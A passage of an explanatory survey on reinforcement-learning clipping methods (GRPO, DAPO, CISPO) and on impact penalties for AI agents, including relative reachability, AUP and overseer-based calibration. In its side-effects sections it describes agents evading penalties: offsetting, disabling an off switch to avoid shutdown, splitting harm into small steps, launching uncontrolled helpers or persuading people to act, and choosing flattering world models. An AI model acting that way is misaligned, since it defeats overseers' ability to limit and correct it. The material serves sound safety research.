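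These gains are unreliable. In ordinary training with random rewards, the later version improved by 26.8 points on average, mainly because four of its eight runs did very well. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. This variation may explain why researchers who compared small sets of runs with and without clipping reached opposite conclusions.

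*Checking the Checkers*, a survey from October 2026, lists the cause of the gains as an open question and notes that the main studies used different prompts, models and clipping. The effect on entropy is much less disputed, since Park and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that clipping lowers it under random rewards. It is still uncertain how often this makes a model more accurate. Clipping doesn't select for good habits, so the result depends on whether the habits that become more common are good ones.

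The survey recommends that researchers compare their results against a run with random rewards, test more than one family of models, and use problems newer than the models' training data. Otherwise, an improvement that any reward would have produced could look like evidence for a new method.

### Raising the upper limit

The simplest correction is to raise the upper limit and keep the lower one. *DAPO*, an open training recipe, calls this "clip-higher" and sets the limits on the probability ratio at 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above it. A token with probability 0.01 can then gain 0.0028 in one update instead of 0.002, and could pass 0.5 after 16 updates at the limit instead of 22.

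In *DAPO*'s tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the higher limit prevented entropy collapse. Adding it to a partly improved version of GRPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 36% to 38%. The full recipe reached 50%, so most of its improvement came from other changes.

The asymmetry remains under the higher limit. A token with probability 0.5 can now gain 0.14, still 50 times as much as a token at 0.01. The higher limit also weakens the protection for every token with positive advantage. Ten updates at the limit now multiply a token's probability by about 12, up from about 6 under the old one.

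Removing the upper limit altogether is riskier. In Park and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs without the limit, instead of 2. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs with no clipping at all, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and performance fell sharply.

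### Limiting the weight instead of removing the token

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, introduced another correction with its M1 model in 2025. Its engineers had noticed that clipping often excluded rare words from updates, including words such as "However" and "Wait" that a model uses when it starts to question its own reasoning. They took 16 gradient steps on each batch, so a word that passed the limit early contributed nothing to the later steps.

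Their method, CISPO, keeps every token in the update but limits its weight. In ordinary training, a token's gradient is its advantage times its ratio times the gradient of its log probability. CISPO replaces the ratio with

min(r, 1 + ε_high)

and treats the result as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with CISPO matched *DAPO*'s accuracy in half as many steps.

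The table compares the weights that the three methods give a token. MiniMax tuned the limit for CISPO, but the table uses 1.28 as an illustration to make the methods easier to compare.

| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO, limits of 0.2 | *DAPO*, 0.2 and 0.28 | CISPO, limit of 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
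| Negative | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.28 |

CISPO is safer in the last row, where ordinary clipping has no upper limit. In the second and third rows, it lacks the protection that ratio clipping was meant to provide, so a token's probability keeps rising after it has already tripled, or keeps falling after it has already dropped. CISPO therefore limits the training signal but not how far the model's behaviour moves.

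The third row may be the most dangerous, because blocking large falls of this kind was enough to prevent collapse in Qi and colleagues' tests. CISPO's weight shrinks as the ratio falls, but a token at a ratio of 0.5 still receives half its original push.

Park and colleagues' results suggest correcting the bias by tightening the lower limit and leaving the upper limit unchanged, since tightening the lower limit raised entropy when rewards were random. With ε at 0.1 on that side, training would stop pushing a token down once it had lost a tenth of its probability instead of a fifth. The model would learn less from each bad answer, and rare tokens would still gain probability as slowly as before, but more of them would stay likely enough to appear in a good answer.

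## Can an agent's side effects be capped?

Limits on training restrict how a model's behaviour changes, but an agent can do lasting damage with a single action even if training has hardly changed the model. An agent asked to free disk space might delete the only backup. No designer can list every such mistake in advance, so researchers have looked for ways to limit an agent's total effect on the world, whatever form it takes.

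Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that an AI maximize

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ is the weight of the penalty. u has an upper bound that the AI can approach without much difficulty, but R has none. If the AI finds the best policy, the bound on u lets the penalty cap the AI's impact, for the same reason as with the fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. For example, if u runs from 0 to 10 and doing nothing scores 0 on both u and R, the impact of the best policy is at most 10/μ.

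R compares the world where the AI is switched on with the world where it never was. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals describes each possible world by billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of values. KL divergence can't serve as R because it would be infinite, since the AI is certainly on in one case and certainly off in the other.

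This version of R does have a bound, since a probability can't change by more than 1, but it can be tiny even when the change is enormous. If the AI replaced a billion equally likely combinations with a billion different ones, R would be a billionth, although the total variation distance between the two cases would be 1, the maximum.

### A penalty weight compared with a budget

Suppose the agent freeing disk space can clear temporary files, for a reward of 8 and an impact of 1, or delete the backup, for a reward of 10 and an impact of 6. Doing nothing has a reward and an impact of 0. The table shows the best choice as the reward for deleting the backup rises, under three penalty weights and under an impact budget (a hard cap on impact) of 2.

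| Reward for deleting the backup | Weight 1 | Weight 4 | Weight 10 | Budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clear files | Clear files | Do nothing | Clear files |
| 20 | Delete backup | Clear files | Do nothing | Clear files |
| 50 | Delete backup | Delete backup | Do nothing | Clear files |

Once the reward for deleting the backup passes 48, no weight makes clearing the files the best choice, much as no coefficient worked in the cosine example. If a developer started with a heavy penalty and gradually lowered it, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to deleting the backup. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower μ a million times without effect, then skip the safe range at the next step.

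The budget also has faults. Impact within the budget isn't penalized, so with a budget of 7 the agent would delete the backup for an extra reward of 0.01, while with a penalty weight of 1 it would need an extra 5. And if clearing the files had an impact of 3, a budget of 2 would leave the agent idle.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues object to hard constraints for the second reason. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't break the eggs. They prefer a penalty large enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough to let it cook. This works only if the reward reflects how much people want each result, because an inflated reward could outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

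### Two measures of impact

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent can no longer do. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of its environment:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, and the sum covers all N possible states x. In the simplest version, reach is 1 if the agent can get from one state to the other and 0 if it can't. In a world with 100 states, pushing a box into a corner might put 40 of them out of reach, an impact of 0.4, while pushing it across open floor might put only 5 out of reach, an impact of 0.05. A cruder measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state would give both moves an impact of 1 if neither is exactly reversible.

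Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could earn on that goal after taking action a in state s. The formulas are

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

scale = Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty/scale

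Suppose three auxiliary goals would be worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent did nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after some action. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 20, so the agent loses 0.2λ of reward for taking the action.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that a broken machine makes most goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In one test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

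Dividing by the scale makes λ easier to interpret, but it can also make completing a task count as a large side effect. In most of the tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty divided by the scale was 1. The task reward was also 1, so finishing earned 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

### Tests in small and larger worlds

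The early experiments used gridworlds, simple board-like environments. In one from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a box blocks the shortest path to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per step. A hidden score subtracts another 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Two standard learning agents earned high rewards but ignored whether anyone could move the box back.

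Turner and colleagues tested AUP on a version of this task and four others. In the other four, the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, leave its off switch alone, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and let a pallet reach a person.

| Method | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, early version | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
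| AUP, planning ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, no planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalizing only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Krakovna and colleagues' improved version of relative reachability passed their own three tests, as did attainable utility. But they used the hidden score to choose each penalty's weight from eight values, and the designer of a real system would not have that score.

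*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which called side effects "a large and unsolved problem", introduced a harder test. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Damage to green cells counts as a side effect and does not affect the reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in SafeLife with PPO, with and without an AUP penalty based on a single auxiliary goal.

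| Task | Reward compared with PPO alone | Side effects compared with PPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | About equal | About 75% |

An agent given a simpler penalty for every changed cell did less damage in two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned none.

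The weight mattered here too. Raising its final value, λ, from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values the agent stopped moving. The size of the benefit is uncertain. With the default settings, the agent caused 28% as many side effects as PPO on the first task in the main comparison, but just over half as many in a separate set of runs on the same task. The researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, so the results don't show how well its caution carries over to new levels.

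### Compared with what?

The failures in the gridworld table come partly from the choice of baseline. A penalty based on comparing the world with its starting state also counts changes that the agent did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt because the customer would have eaten it, which would have changed the world irreversibly.

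Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another, called offsetting. An agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

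The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, then has no reason to reverse it. But doing nothing isn't always safe. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so the baseline includes the damage from the crash, and the car isn't penalized for spilling its passenger's coffee. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but a designer would have to define one for each kind of task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats this as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

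The stepwise baseline also removes the agent's incentive to correct harmful effects of its earlier actions. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

One reply is to return to the never-acted baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the result of its task lasts, so that it loses reward if it undoes the result. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest mapping causes and effects instead, so that the agent may undo steps towards its goal, such as opening the door, but not consequences of the goal, such as an unbroken vase. That requires a causal model of the task and a clear point when the task is complete.

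### Changes that people want

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages improvements. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that stays on can do more than one that someone has switched off, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage disabling the switch. In the gridworld table, the version that penalized only losses failed the off-switch test.

Penalizing all change can also lead an agent to choose a small harmful change over a larger harmless one. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it would choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising λ would never make the controller switch to the harmless process, and would eventually shut the plant down.

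Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but then they have to specify those values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose exempting the wanted effect from the penalty. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random process picks one. R compares only worlds in which the chosen stock beats all the others. This happens one time in a thousand without the AI, and the AI can make it much more likely without being penalized. Any other change still counts toward the penalty. The method works only if people can describe the wanted result in advance and that result could plausibly happen without the AI.

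### Harm in small steps

A limit on each action has the same weakness as a limit on each training update, because small permitted changes can add up. With a limit of 2 per action, the agent could delete the backup in six parts, each with an impact of 1. A limit on total impact across the task would prevent this, but a long, useful task would also reach that limit.

A total budget on side effects fails if the measure underestimates the effect of individual steps. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. Disabling the switch immediately seems almost harmless compared with waiting one step, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the next step. With an auxiliary goal of staying on and the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the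 comparison were with being shut down.

The remedy is to simulate what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and compare that with doing nothing from the start. AUP passed the off-switch test when it planned nine steps ahead in this way. A fixed horizon misses later effects, so Krakovna and colleagues derive a formula that covers all future steps, but it requires a model of the environment. Simulating inaction can also misjudge sensible plans. Lindner and colleagues point out that it treats an agent that jumps as if it could not control its landing.

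Harm can also be split between agents. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and suggest making each one indifferent to whether the others exist. But in another example, they use this kind of indifference to produce a large joint effect. Two AIs help aim a laser at an asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each considers only the case in which the other is off and the laser misses, so each counts as low-impact, yet together they deflect the asteroid. Indifference therefore can't prevent harms that arise only from the agents' combined actions. Armstrong and Levinstein describe their suggestion as a patch, with no proof that other loopholes don't exist.

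### Helpers outside the measure

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can do, so an agent might avoid the penalty by acting through a helper. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) summarizes Armstrong's 2020 argument that if a measure penalizes gains in the agent's own abilities, the agent can build a powerful helper that it does not control, and the helper's abilities won't count. A language-model agent might launch a second agent with its own account, or persuade a person to act for it.

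Building a helper doesn't directly defeat a penalty on lost abilities, such as relative reachability, because the penalty still applies to whatever the agent can no longer do. But greater power does weaken the penalty, since a sufficiently powerful agent could change the world drastically and still reach nearly every state it could reach before.

A measure of the world itself, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of measurements, includes the effects of an agent's helpers. It depends on predictions, though, and Naiff and Goel warn that an agent that calculates its own impact has an incentive to adopt a model of the world in which its actions seem harmless. A separate system could make the predictions, but it would miss any effects that only the agent foresees.

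### Adjusting the weight to meet a target

Even with a good measure of side effects, somebody has to choose the penalty's weight. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adjusts a system's caution during use so that its average loss meets a target in the long run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies this method to language-model agents with a penalty based on AUP.

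In their system, a main model rates the usefulness U of each possible action, and several smaller models, the overseers, give it scores qᵢ. The impact of action a is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action a₀:

Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ. It then observes a loss ℓ, which runs from 0 for a harmless outcome to 1 for a bad one, and updates the weight:

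λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the target rate and η is a step size. Lagrangian training uses almost the same rule, but here the update follows each action instead of each training batch. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless outcomes to cancel one bad one, so λ stays level only if one outcome in 20 is bad.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If λ starts at λ₀ and reaches λ_T after T actions, then

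average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT)

When λ is above some level L, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the system always takes the default action. If that action is harmless, λ stops rising, so it never exceeds L + η. The average loss can then exceed the target by at most ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

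The proof assumes that a harmless default exists in every situation, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default, and that the system observes its losses. Late reports only slow the approach to the target, and random errors average out, but a judge that consistently overlooks some harm leaves a lasting gap between the measured rate and the true rate.

Lekeufack and colleagues allow for systems that need several steps to become safe, such as a robot that can't change course immediately. In their simulation of a robot crossing a square among recorded pedestrians, the robot avoided collisions only if η was large enough for it to react in time.

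Overman and Bayati tested their system on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 actions.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*, violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*, violations | Reward |
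|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets, both in the games and in a test with a coding agent that sometimes had instructions to insert security flaws. In the games, though, Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and its counts determined the default action, the updates to λ and the final results. The games therefore show that the controller can meet a target for violations as counted by one judge, whether or not that judge is right.

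The penalty also shares AUP's problem with good changes. It penalizes an action that the overseers rate as more honest than the default as much as one they rate as less honest by the same amount. After many harmless outcomes, λ can also fall below zero, and the formula then rewards impact. Overman and Bayati prevented this in the coding test by stopping λ at zero.

They also compared their method with a fixed AUP weight in a gridworld where an agent crosses land whose wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. When both agents did harm on about 22.5% of steps, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, and the one with the fixed weight earned 62. In sample runs, the agent with the adjustable weight did less harm in summer (61 versus 88) but more in winter (55 versus 19), and more in total (116 versus 107). The controller counted how often the agent did harm and did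 not account for the amount of harm each time.

Overman and Bayati accept that a limit on a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If L is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the bound allows 11 bad outcomes beyond the target, however low the target is. Starting λ at L reduces the allowance to one, which is still too many if the outcome is the loss of the only backup. If λ started at L and the target were zero, λ would never fall, and the agent would always take the default action.
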